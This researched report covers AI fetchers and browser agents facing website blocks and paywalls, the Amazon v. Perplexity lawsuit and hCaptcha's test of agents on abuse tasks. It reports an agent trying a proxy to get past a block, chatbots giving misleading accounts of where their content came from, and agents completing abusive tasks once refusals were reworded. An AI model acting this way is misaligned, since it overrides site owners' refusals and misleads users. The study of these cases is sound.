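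The finding is narrower than the paper's statement that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor" robots.txt. Both test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so the researchers never saw a fetcher visit a site that disallowed it. OpenAI could in principle use a copy of the file that another of its crawlers had fetched. The researchers also couldn't rule out that xAI's fetcher had requested the file, because the fetcher looks like an ordinary browser and they couldn't add their tag to the robots.txt address.

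xAI's fetcher resembles the visitor in Cloudflare's logs in several ways. It gave a browser's name, used a new address for almost every request and spread its requests over about 1,260 networks. In a sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or phone providers and only 38 from hosting companies. But xAI's fetcher did this on sites that welcomed it. The pattern makes xAI very hard to block, but doesn't show a reaction to a block, which is what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of.

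A site's content can also reach a chatbot's answers through search engines, even when the chatbot's own fetcher fully complies with the site's rules. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots often repeated details that the researchers had served only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had indexed a page, blocking crawlers in robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep the content out of answers. Cloudflare avoided this problem by using new domains that no search engine had indexed.

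### Who chose to keep trying

Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that Perplexity's language model decided to disguise itself. Software outside the model typically sets the browser's name and the network address. The scale of the reported traffic also suggests that the disguise was set up in advance, though Cloudflare couldn't see inside Perplexity's system.

The 2026 measurements support this distinction. Chen and colleagues found that rewording their questions did not change any fetcher's behaviour. The companies' fetchers also handled errors differently. After a 403, OpenAI's and Anthropic's stopped at one request, while xAI's sent at least four, several of them at the same time. After a temporary server error, Anthropic's again stopped at one request, while OpenAI's tried at least three times. When a server's response specified a ten-second wait, none of the three waited and then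 retried.

A chatbot's own account may reveal little about how the software that fetches pages for it behaves. Harrison describes an earlier dispute, from June 2024, in which a website owner who had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt asked it about one of his articles and received a summary. When he asked how this was possible, the chatbot replied that it could not "ethically access or summarize" restricted content. His logs showed that an automated browser had fetched the page without giving Perplexity's name, so the software had not followed the rule the chatbot stated.

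In the Expedia test, o4-mini tried a public proxy. Its developer could have trained the model not to do this, or the agent's builders could have removed the option. Training the model would not stop a fetcher from changing its identity before the model receives any text. A researcher who studied only the model's actions would also miss the circumvention, because the record would show one successful page request.

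The company that runs the fetcher is therefore mainly responsible, because the user asked a question and couldn't have known that the site had refused the first visit. Using a supplier doesn't change this much. If Perplexity sent requests through Browserbase after a site had blocked it, Perplexity chose that route and could have set its software not to use it after a refusal. Perplexity isn't responsible for requests from Browserbase's other customers, so how much blame it deserves depends partly on how many of the disputed 3–6 million requests were its own.

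A company can fix this in its fetching software by treating a 403 as final for every route it controls, including rented browsers, and by passing the refusal to the model so that the user is told. A site owner could then block the company's fetcher with one rule.

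## How AI browsers answer questions about blocked and paywalled news articles

Firewall rules that block fetchers by name can't easily block an agent whose browser looks like any other. News publishers faced this problem in autumn 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, like Perplexity's Comet. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), two researchers from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked both browsers for articles that publishers had paywalled or closed to AI companies.

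### What Atlas and Comet returned

The researchers asked Atlas and Comet for the full text of a 9,000-word article that MIT Technology Review reserves for subscribers, and both returned it. Given the same request, the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that they couldn't open the article because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers.

Neither of the magazine's two barriers was designed for an AI browser. Its crawler block applies to programs by name, but Atlas and Comet appear in a site's logs as normal Chrome sessions. Its paywall covers up the text for people who haven't subscribed, but an agent can still read it.

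The researchers tested one article and don't report how many times they tried, so the test shows that the browsers could return paywalled text but not how often they would. According to MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, which cites an Indian newspaper's report, the technology site Gadgets 360 made the same request after the article appeared and was refused. Straight Arrow News' *AI can now get past news paywalls* also describes agents refusing to retrieve paywalled text. The companies may have changed their products, or the agents may respond differently from one attempt to the next.

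Atlas, unlike Comet, seemed to avoid opening pages from publishers that were suing OpenAI. When the researchers asked for a summary of an article in PCMag, whose parent company had sued OpenAI that April, Atlas pieced one together from tweets about the article, republished versions, mentions in other outlets and related coverage. When they asked about a New York Times article, it summarised reporting on the same subject from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. Three of those four had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

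### Text that has already reached the browser

MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer use overlay paywalls. The server sends the whole article to every visitor, and the page then covers it with a prompt to subscribe or log in. An agent that works from the page's code still receives the article, even though a person sees only the prompt.

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, which check the visitor's account and send the full text only to subscribers. An agent without a login can't find the rest of the article hidden in the page, even if its browser passes for a person's.

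An agent that reads through an overlay defeats the paywall's purpose, though it doesn't deceive the server or break into an account. In their 2026 test, described earlier, Liu and colleagues counted reading text hidden behind a paywall as a violation. But the agent may never have detected the paywall, just as DeepSeek-R1 never detected the BBC's privacy banner. An agent that misses an overlay doesn't choose to get around it, so the remedy is up to the developer, who could have the software leave out text that the page hides from the user.

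AI browsers run a page's scripts, so they can read articles that those scripts load, which many ordinary fetchers miss. Chen and colleagues found that answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also left out text stored inside the scripts themselves.

When an agent reads an article behind an overlay paywall, the publisher loses the sale. The visit also looks human in the publisher's logs, which can cost it advertising revenue. Digiday's *No playbook, just pressure* reports that some advertisers had withdrawn spending because publishers couldn't tell agents from people.

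A publisher can close this gap by moving to a server-side paywall, though stricter access controls can also inconvenience human readers. *Fighting bots is fighting humans* quotes the writer Molly White's fear that websites protecting themselves from AI scrapers will go too far "in the anti-human direction". The essay argues against making everyone register before an article loads. A publisher with a server-side paywall can still leave some articles open, but unregistered visitors can't read the full text of the others.

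### Answers assembled from other sources

Atlas did not bypass the publishers' barriers to produce its PCMag and New York Times answers. It apparently never opened the pages, so even a perfect server-side paywall would have made no difference.

The PCMag summary was more useful to the person asking than the New York Times summary because it was still about the article the researchers had named. The New York Times summary was about the article's topic, so it could have left out anything that only the Times had reported. Another travel site could often replace Expedia, but other newspapers can't replace a particular newspaper when someone asks what that newspaper reported.

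The publisher's loss also depends on what the agent substitutes for the article. If four other outlets covered an event independently, the Times loses a visit much as it does when a reader picks up a rival paper. If an agent reconstructs an exclusive story from quotations and posts, the user gets the substance of the Times's own work, and the paper gets no visit or chance to sell a subscription.

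Such reconstruction works better when more of the article is available elsewhere. Henk van Ess, who writes about online research, tested AI tools on leading paywalled publications in June 2025. Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news* reports that chatbots produced accurate summaries in up to half of cases, particularly when others had already discussed or quoted the article. Sonali Verma of the International News Media Association ran a similar experiment and told Straight Arrow News that the tools reassembled the gist of articles from screenshots and reader comments.

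Sometimes a full copy of a blocked or paywalled article is available elsewhere. Waugh (2025), in *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*, describes businesses that collect publishers' text and supply it to AI companies, some of which openly advertise that they can get through paywalls. Search companies can be another source. The New York Times and three other papers have sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine. Rijo (2026) reports in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* that the Times found in a test that Brave's API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one Times story.

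That is one story from a test by the plaintiff, so it doesn't show how often Brave returns whole articles. But when an AI system gets an article's text this way, the newspaper's logs have no record of a visit from that system, so the newspaper can't use them to trace how the article reached an answer.

### What the user is told

A good answer to the New York Times request would begin with something like "I didn't open the Times article. This summary is based on Reuters and the Associated Press." The user could then decide whether the substitute was good enough. The Tow Center researchers list the outlets Atlas used but don't discuss whether Atlas explained why it left out the Times.

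Asking an AI tool how it got its information may not produce a reliable answer. Dominic Ponsford of Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, asked ChatGPT to chart the Telegraph's profits using his site's reporting. It gave figures for most years from 2005 to 2023, although the site's archive is behind a paywall. When he asked how it had obtained them, he got what he calls a "highly misleading explanation". Other publications may also have printed the figures, so a user couldn't tell from them alone whether ChatGPT had read the archive.

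In February 2025, the Tow Center measured a related problem for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

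The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

Some tools also identified articles they should not have been able to access. Perplexity Pro recognised nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had disallowed its crawler. The free version of Perplexity recognised all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had also disallowed the crawler. The researchers suggest that Perplexity may have ignored National Geographic's robots.txt file, but acknowledge that it could have found the text elsewhere. National Geographic's overlay makes it harder to tell which happened, because any program that loads one of its pages may receive the full article and pass it on.

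The tools did badly at this task even when they had permission to read the source, so blocking does not explain most of the errors. None of the 20 publishers blocked the crawler that Microsoft's Copilot relies on, yet Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

Blocking makes errors harder to discover because it leads the tools to cite copies. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News version of a USA Today article instead. That link worked, but 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers cited addresses that led to error pages, leaving readers with a publisher's name but no article to check.

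The test is limited because the researchers ran each query only once, used tools from early 2025, and asked chatbots to identify quotations, which people rarely do. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) cites a newer test by Wired in which some AI platforms still gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That test covered only one event.

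An AI service's report of a block can be out of date. Chen and colleagues set up pages that returned an error, such as a 403, when a service first requested them, then repaired the pages and asked the service about them again. Anthropic's service made no new request and kept reporting the error for as long as they checked, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service made no new request for about 25 minutes. After that it fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials its answer still gave the old error. AI services may therefore keep reporting a newspaper's page as blocked for some time after the newspaper lifts the block.

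Corrections can also be slow to appear because these services reuse stored pages. None of them showed ordinary users how old its copy was. If a newspaper corrects a false statement an hour after publication, a chatbot may still repeat the statement the next morning and cite the corrected article as its source.

Many readers know that AI answers about the news are imperfect but keep asking anyway, according to a February 2026 article by the Columbia Journalism Review researchers. General caution doesn't help them identify which answers came from the article they named and which came from a substitute.

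### Whether an agent may read what its user may read

Publishers object that AI companies use their reporting in these answers without paying for it. The Chicago Tribune (2025) sued Perplexity in December 2025 and named Comet among the products at issue. In its complaint, the paper argues that Perplexity deprives it of visits, subscriptions and licence fees. It lets search engines index its articles because it expects them to send readers to its site, but it says it never permitted Perplexity to use the articles for AI answers.

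In its lawsuit, the Tribune also alleges that Perplexity's products attribute invented material to it and omit parts of its articles without disclosing this. According to ARY News' *Chicago Tribune sues Perplexity AI for copyright infringement and paywall bypassing*, the newspaper further alleges that Comet bypasses its paywall to provide detailed summaries.

The usual reply is that a reader's agent may read whatever that reader may read. This is convincing for a Wall Street Journal subscriber who logs in and asks an agent to summarise an article. The subscriber has paid the newspaper and could have read the article aloud to an assistant and asked for a summary. The publisher's adverts may get less attention, but that also happens when people skim.

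The reply doesn't cover the MIT Technology Review test, which involved a subscriber-only article. If the user hasn't subscribed, the agent is reading something the magazine offers only to subscribers. The box over the article makes that condition clear, and it still applies even though the magazine sends the text to everyone.

Even when a user pays for access to an article, what the AI company does with the text afterwards can be a problem. Unlike the company behind an AI browser, a human assistant who hears an article read aloud doesn't usually answer millions of other people's questions. OpenAI said that it would not train on pages that had blocked its scraper, but that ChatGPT would remember "key details" from what Atlas users browsed. The Tow Center researchers found it unclear how much OpenAI was learning from articles that subscribers opened for the agent. Chen and colleagues showed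 that companies reuse one user's fetched page for others, but they studied pages requested by the companies' fetchers, not articles open in a subscriber's browser. A company could solve much of this problem by using a subscriber's article only for that subscriber.

In late 2025, one publishing executive told Digiday that AI browsers were a "3 percent problem" at a time when publishers had several 10 percent problems. The executives were more worried about Google adding similar agents to Chrome, which far more people use. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) still describes the audience for chatbot news as small but growing.

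### After Atlas

OpenAI has since retired Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026. The company moved the browser's abilities into its ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension that can see the user's open tabs, according to Shivam's *OpenAI is shutting down ChatGPT Atlas*.

The new products handle logins differently. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the desktop app's browser keeps its own cookies and logins, so a subscriber has to sign in to a newspaper there. The Chrome extension can use a session where the user is already signed in. OpenAI also offers a cloud browser that can continue a task in the background.

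By default, ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new website in the desktop app, but the publisher has no part in the decision. OpenAI's guide to the app doesn't cover how the agent treats text behind an overlay or whether it still avoids publishers that are suing the company. To find out, a publisher could ask each product for one of its paywalled articles, first without a subscription and then with one, and check the text it returns and what the agent tells the user about the source.

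## Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent built into Comet was shopping on Amazon.com through customers' accounts. Customers had asked the agent to do this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Perplexity at a preliminary stage, but it didn't decide whether a customer's consent outweighs the site's refusal. The case was still ongoing in December 2026.

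### What Comet did and how Amazon responded

The appeals court's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how Perplexity's agent, called the Assistant, works. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer, like Chrome. When the user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If the user has logged in, the Assistant works inside the user's account, which holds past orders, delivery addresses and payment details.

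In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traces the dispute to November 2024, before Comet existed, and a feature called "Buy with Pro". Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make it hard for customers to return products. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

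Comet, which came out in 2025, used the customers' own accounts instead. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint, which describes what happened next. On 4 August, the day Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to act openly in the store and that Comet's agent could not operate there. According to Amazon, he denied that Comet was "agentic". On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of private customer accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get past the barrier.

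If that is true, Perplexity's staff circumvented the barrier, and the language model had no part in the decision. The appeals court made no finding on this. It noted that the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon's block first worked. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove intent, because browser makers often release updates. Perplexity's code changes or internal messages would be better evidence.

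The warnings are better documented. The appeals court's account of the facts includes one to Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release and another after it. Kaba sent the formal letter on 31 October 2025, demanding that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents. The letter gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on 3 November to agree.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could compare products but could not use a customer's account to buy one. Perplexity therefore had a commercial reason not to identify the Assistant.

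### The claims and the defence

Amazon based its claims on two laws against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can sue under it for losses of at least $5,000 in a year. California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), defines access more broadly.

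Kaba's letter also lists harms to customers. The Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also worried about security because researchers had shown that outsiders could trick Comet into giving away users' data.

Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity publicly called Amazon's legal threats "bullying". Perplexity also said that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon does have an interest in shoppers viewing its pages themselves, and it launched its own agentic products in 2025. That explains why Amazon might want to block Comet, but it doesn't affect whether Amazon was entitled to do so.

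In its legal defence, Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It said Amazon's servers sent each page to the customer's computer, which sent Perplexity only screenshots. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card number at the checkout. On this view, any intention behind the Assistant's actions was the customer's.

Amazon replied that the Assistant, unlike Safari, decides what to click and gets its directions from Perplexity's servers. In a filing summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even when it goes through a customer's computer.

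### The rulings up to December 2026

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued. To get one, it had to show, among other things, that it would probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the order on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also considered it essentially undisputed that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding, partly on employees' time building tools to block Comet.

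The judge's order barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems or creating accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

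At the June hearing, the three appeal judges seemed unconvinced that an agent gains authorised access through its user, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). They still cancelled the injunction on 4 August. They based that decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to rule on whether the user could authorise the access.

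The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They called a somewhat worse shopping experience an abstract injury, and doubted that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for it. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, which was a site other than Amazon.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' power to set terms for AI agents entering secure systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

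The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now alleges Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the August ruling accepted a particular description of how those servers work, but it is an allegation by the losing side.

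Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had cut some claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

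The court's refusal to dismiss those claims only lets Amazon try to prove them. The claims could be consistent with the August ruling if the Assistant works differently on Apple's mobile devices, for instance if Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly. A claim about employees could also be consistent with the ruling, because an employee who opens Amazon's site is a person accessing it.

### Why the appeals court said that the user "accesses" Amazon

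Under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity accessed its computers and did so without authorisation. Chesney's order dealt mostly with authorisation, but the appeals court addressed only access.

The court began with the path the data takes, adopting the description in a brief by digital-rights groups led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the customer's computer. The Assistant analyses the displayed page and may send information about it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers.

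The court then asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which includes companies but not software, so the Assistant couldn't be responsible. The judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court defined "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. They concluded that the customer enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

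This result was also supported by the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so that people know in advance what is a crime. The judges noted that if Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, its customers might be guilty of helping it. They thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make it a crime to use a shopping assistant.

The case could also affect researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that journalists study online platforms with tools that rely on volunteers' accounts. If a platform could make those tools illegal by refusing them access, it could shut out people investigating it.

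The weakest part of the ruling is its treatment of control. The court says the Assistant can't work without instructions from Perplexity's servers, but it doesn't say how much more control would make those instructions count as access. It expressly leaves open how a case with different facts would be decided. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls this threshold an invisible line and expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs as courts look for it.

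The ruling also makes an operator's legal protection depend on where the agent's browser runs. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections from their own servers to the sites their agents visit. Agents in cloud browsers connect this way, as do the fetchers that ChatGPT and Perplexity use to answer questions, so the August ruling gives their operators much less protection. This incentive is awkward for site owners because it favours the agents they find hardest to recognise.

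The judges lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still block the Assistant by technical means if it can detect the agent. Constantin reports that by September Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

### Whose permission counts

The Ninth Circuit considered authorisation ten years earlier, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' Facebook friends. The users had given permission, but Facebook objected.

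The court found that Power could at first reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough. Facebook then sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power carried on. The court held Power liable for continuing, because its users' consent no longer sufficed once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission.

The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend can give permission to open the box, but the bank can still ban the visitor from the building. A company acting for a user therefore needs the user's consent to use the account, but that consent isn't enough once the site has told the company to stay out.

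Amazon's case resembles Power's in most respects. Like Power, Perplexity had its customers' consent, received a warning letter and continued after a technical block. Kaba's letter cites *Power Ventures* for this reason. The appeals court distinguished the earlier case mainly because the judges in 2016 had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That difference in reasoning is real, but it doesn't overrule the earlier decision. If Amazon shows that Perplexity itself accessed customers' accounts, *Power Ventures* will probably decide authorisation in Amazon's favour.

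The other important precedent, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), involved pages that anyone could open. The data company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn sent it a letter. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favour, reasoning that access "without authorization" probably applies only to pages that normally require permission, such as those behind a password. On that reading, a site that shows a page to everyone has no permission to withdraw. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* relates this line of cases to the Supreme Court's image in *Van Buren* of gates that are either up or down.

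| | *Power Ventures* (2016) | *hiQ* (2022) | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages at issue | Facebook accounts | Public LinkedIn profiles | Password-protected Amazon accounts |
| Account holder's consent | Yes | No login needed | Yes |
| Letter telling the company to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who accessed the site | Power, as the court assumed | hiQ | The user |
| Result under the CFAA | Power liable | hiQ probably not liable | Perplexity probably not liable |

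Anyone can look up prices on Amazon without logging in, just as anyone can view LinkedIn's public profiles. An agent that did only this would have a good defence under *hiQ*, even if its developer's servers made the request. The defence wouldn't extend to a customer's order history or checkout, the parts of the store that Chesney's injunction concerned.

*hiQ* also shows that a victory under the CFAA does not rule out other claims. LinkedIn later persuaded the district court that hiQ had broken its user agreement. The August ruling leaves room for such a claim too. In a footnote, the judges say that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers, and elsewhere they decline to say whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law.

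### The copyright law on technical protection

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 could also apply to an agent that gets past a barrier, regardless of who "accesses" the site in the CFAA's sense. The act forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. WSGR Data Advisor lists the act among the possibilities that the August ruling left undecided.

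The main difficulty is deciding which barriers count as access controls. Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in ordinary operation, it requires a visitor to apply information or go through a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password easily fits this description, but robots.txt doesn't fit it well because a program can fetch the page without opening the file.

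A federal judge in New York took that view in December 2025, dismissing a claim by Ziff Davis, PCMag's parent company, that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt file. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it concerned only this statute, so ignoring robots.txt could still matter under another law.

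A CAPTCHA is a stronger candidate because the page doesn't open until the visitor passes the test. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster would probably win an anti-circumvention claim against a company whose software helped ticket brokers get past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. The protected works were Ticketmaster's own web pages. By that reasoning, an agent that collects only a hotel price, which copyright doesn't protect, could still be circumventing a barrier to the text and pictures on the same page.

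Goldman raises Ticketmaster's case against RMG because the brokers, as he understands it, ran the software themselves. RMG supplied it and passed their requests through its own IP addresses. The August ruling might suggest that only the brokers were responsible, yet Ticketmaster won against RMG. The two results may differ because RMG's servers carried the traffic, while Perplexity's did not, on the facts the appeals court accepted. Another possible explanation is that Amazon has been relying on the wrong law.

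Two lawsuits over search results also rely on the copyright law. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping* (2025) mentions the first, which Reddit filed against Perplexity in October 2025. Reddit also sued three companies, including the data supplier SerpApi, which it accuses of collecting its users' posts from Google's search results. It alleges that they bypassed Google's system for keeping automated visitors out of those results. Reddit says it tested this by publishing a post that only Google's search crawler could read, and that Perplexity repeated the contents within hours.

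This resembles Cloudflare's test with unlisted domains and is good evidence that the text reached Perplexity through Google. It doesn't by itself show whether Perplexity or a supplier obtained the text from Google, or how.

Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 over the same protection system. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises automated queries as ordinary searches and sells the results.

A difficulty for both suits is that Google built the barrier, while Reddit's users generally own the copyright in the posts behind it. A defendant can argue that Google installed its system to protect its own business, without those users' authority. Reddit and Google can answer that the system controls access to the posts as they appear in Google's results, and that the statute doesn't require the copyright owner to build the barrier personally. If courts accept that answer, a search engine's bot defences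 could give legal protection to much of the web it displays.

### What the law implies at each barrier

An IP block alone does little to support a site owner's claim under the CFAA. In *Power Ventures*, the court remarked that bypassing one would not, by itself, amount to unauthorised access. A blocked visitor may not know about the block or may think it was meant for someone else, and an agent that receives a bare 403 is in a similar position. Once the site's owner tells the developer in writing to keep its agents away, the block has only one plausible meaning. Retrying after an ambiguous error therefore carries less legal risk than changing the software to get around the block after a warning letter.

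The effect of a CAPTCHA under the CFAA is unclear. Like the pages in *hiQ*, a public page behind a CAPTCHA doesn't require an account, but it isn't open to everyone either. Copyright law poses the greater risk, judging by the *Ticketmaster* decision. Even if the user solves the CAPTCHA, a court could ask whether the site authorised the program that continues afterwards.

When an agent logs in to a user's account, the user's consent gives the developer considerable protection until the site objects. A developer whose servers enter the account after a clear refusal risks liability under *Power Ventures*. If the agent runs in the customer's own browser, the August ruling suggests that the developer is probably not liable under the CFAA, at least in the Ninth Circuit's states and on similar facts. Courts elsewhere may disagree. An agent that doesn't log in has no such defence, because no account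 holder has given it access.

Violating a site's terms of service doesn't by itself create liability under the CFAA, as the court also said in *Power Ventures*. It can still be a breach of contract, and the customer is the person most likely to have agreed to the terms. Someone who asks Comet to reorder printer ink has probably not checked whether Amazon's terms allow it, and Amazon could close their account. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to research whether they may visit each site they use, but he also sees the case for letting a company enforce such a clear refusal.

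## When agents refuse to get past a barrier and when they comply

A court can hold a developer responsible for sending an agent past a website's refusal, but the agent itself can also decline. In October 2025, the CAPTCHA company hCaptcha tested how often popular agents decline abusive user requests. According to hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the agents attempted nearly every request, and the few refusals were easy to overcome.

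### Five agents and 20 kinds of abuse

hCaptcha's staff chose 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. They gave the tasks to ChatGPT Atlas, Claude Computer Use, Gemini Computer Use, Manus and Perplexity's Comet. The testers first made each request in plain English. If an agent refused, they reworded the request slightly, and if necessary they then tried a very basic trick to disguise it. They left out cases marked "N/A", so no agent has a full 20.

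| Agent | Cases | Completed | Partly completed | Refused | Missing feature | Gave way after one retry | Gave way after several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Comet | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

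Together the agents completed 81 of 89 cases (91%). Only Comet held to a refusal, and it did so twice.

In the two columns on the right, Atlas, Gemini and Comet each gave way in five cases after first refusing. If no case appears in both columns, the agents initially refused at least 15 of the 89 requests, so they had some safeguards, but rewording the request got past most of them. Claude and Manus never refused. hCaptcha's conclusion that "all agents are equally irresponsible" does not reflect this difference.

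hCaptcha also says that when agents failed, it was generally because they lacked a feature. Atlas, for example, couldn't open the browser's developer tools. The table supports this less clearly than the text. Only eight cases remained uncompleted, and two of those were refusals and two were partial completions. That leaves four that a missing feature probably explains, yet the missing-feature column adds up to 16. Claude completed all 18 of its cases and still has three entries there. Perhaps some entries record a feature the agent managed without, but hCaptcha doesn't explain them.

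A missing feature is a poor safeguard in any case, because the developer may add it next month for a perfectly good reason.

### How much the test can show

hCaptcha sells tools for detecting and controlling agents, and it recommends them at the end of its report. Its own staff picked the scenarios, wrote the requests and scored the results. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, repeats the conclusion that developers have no meaningful safeguards, but he is a manager at hCaptcha writing about the same test.

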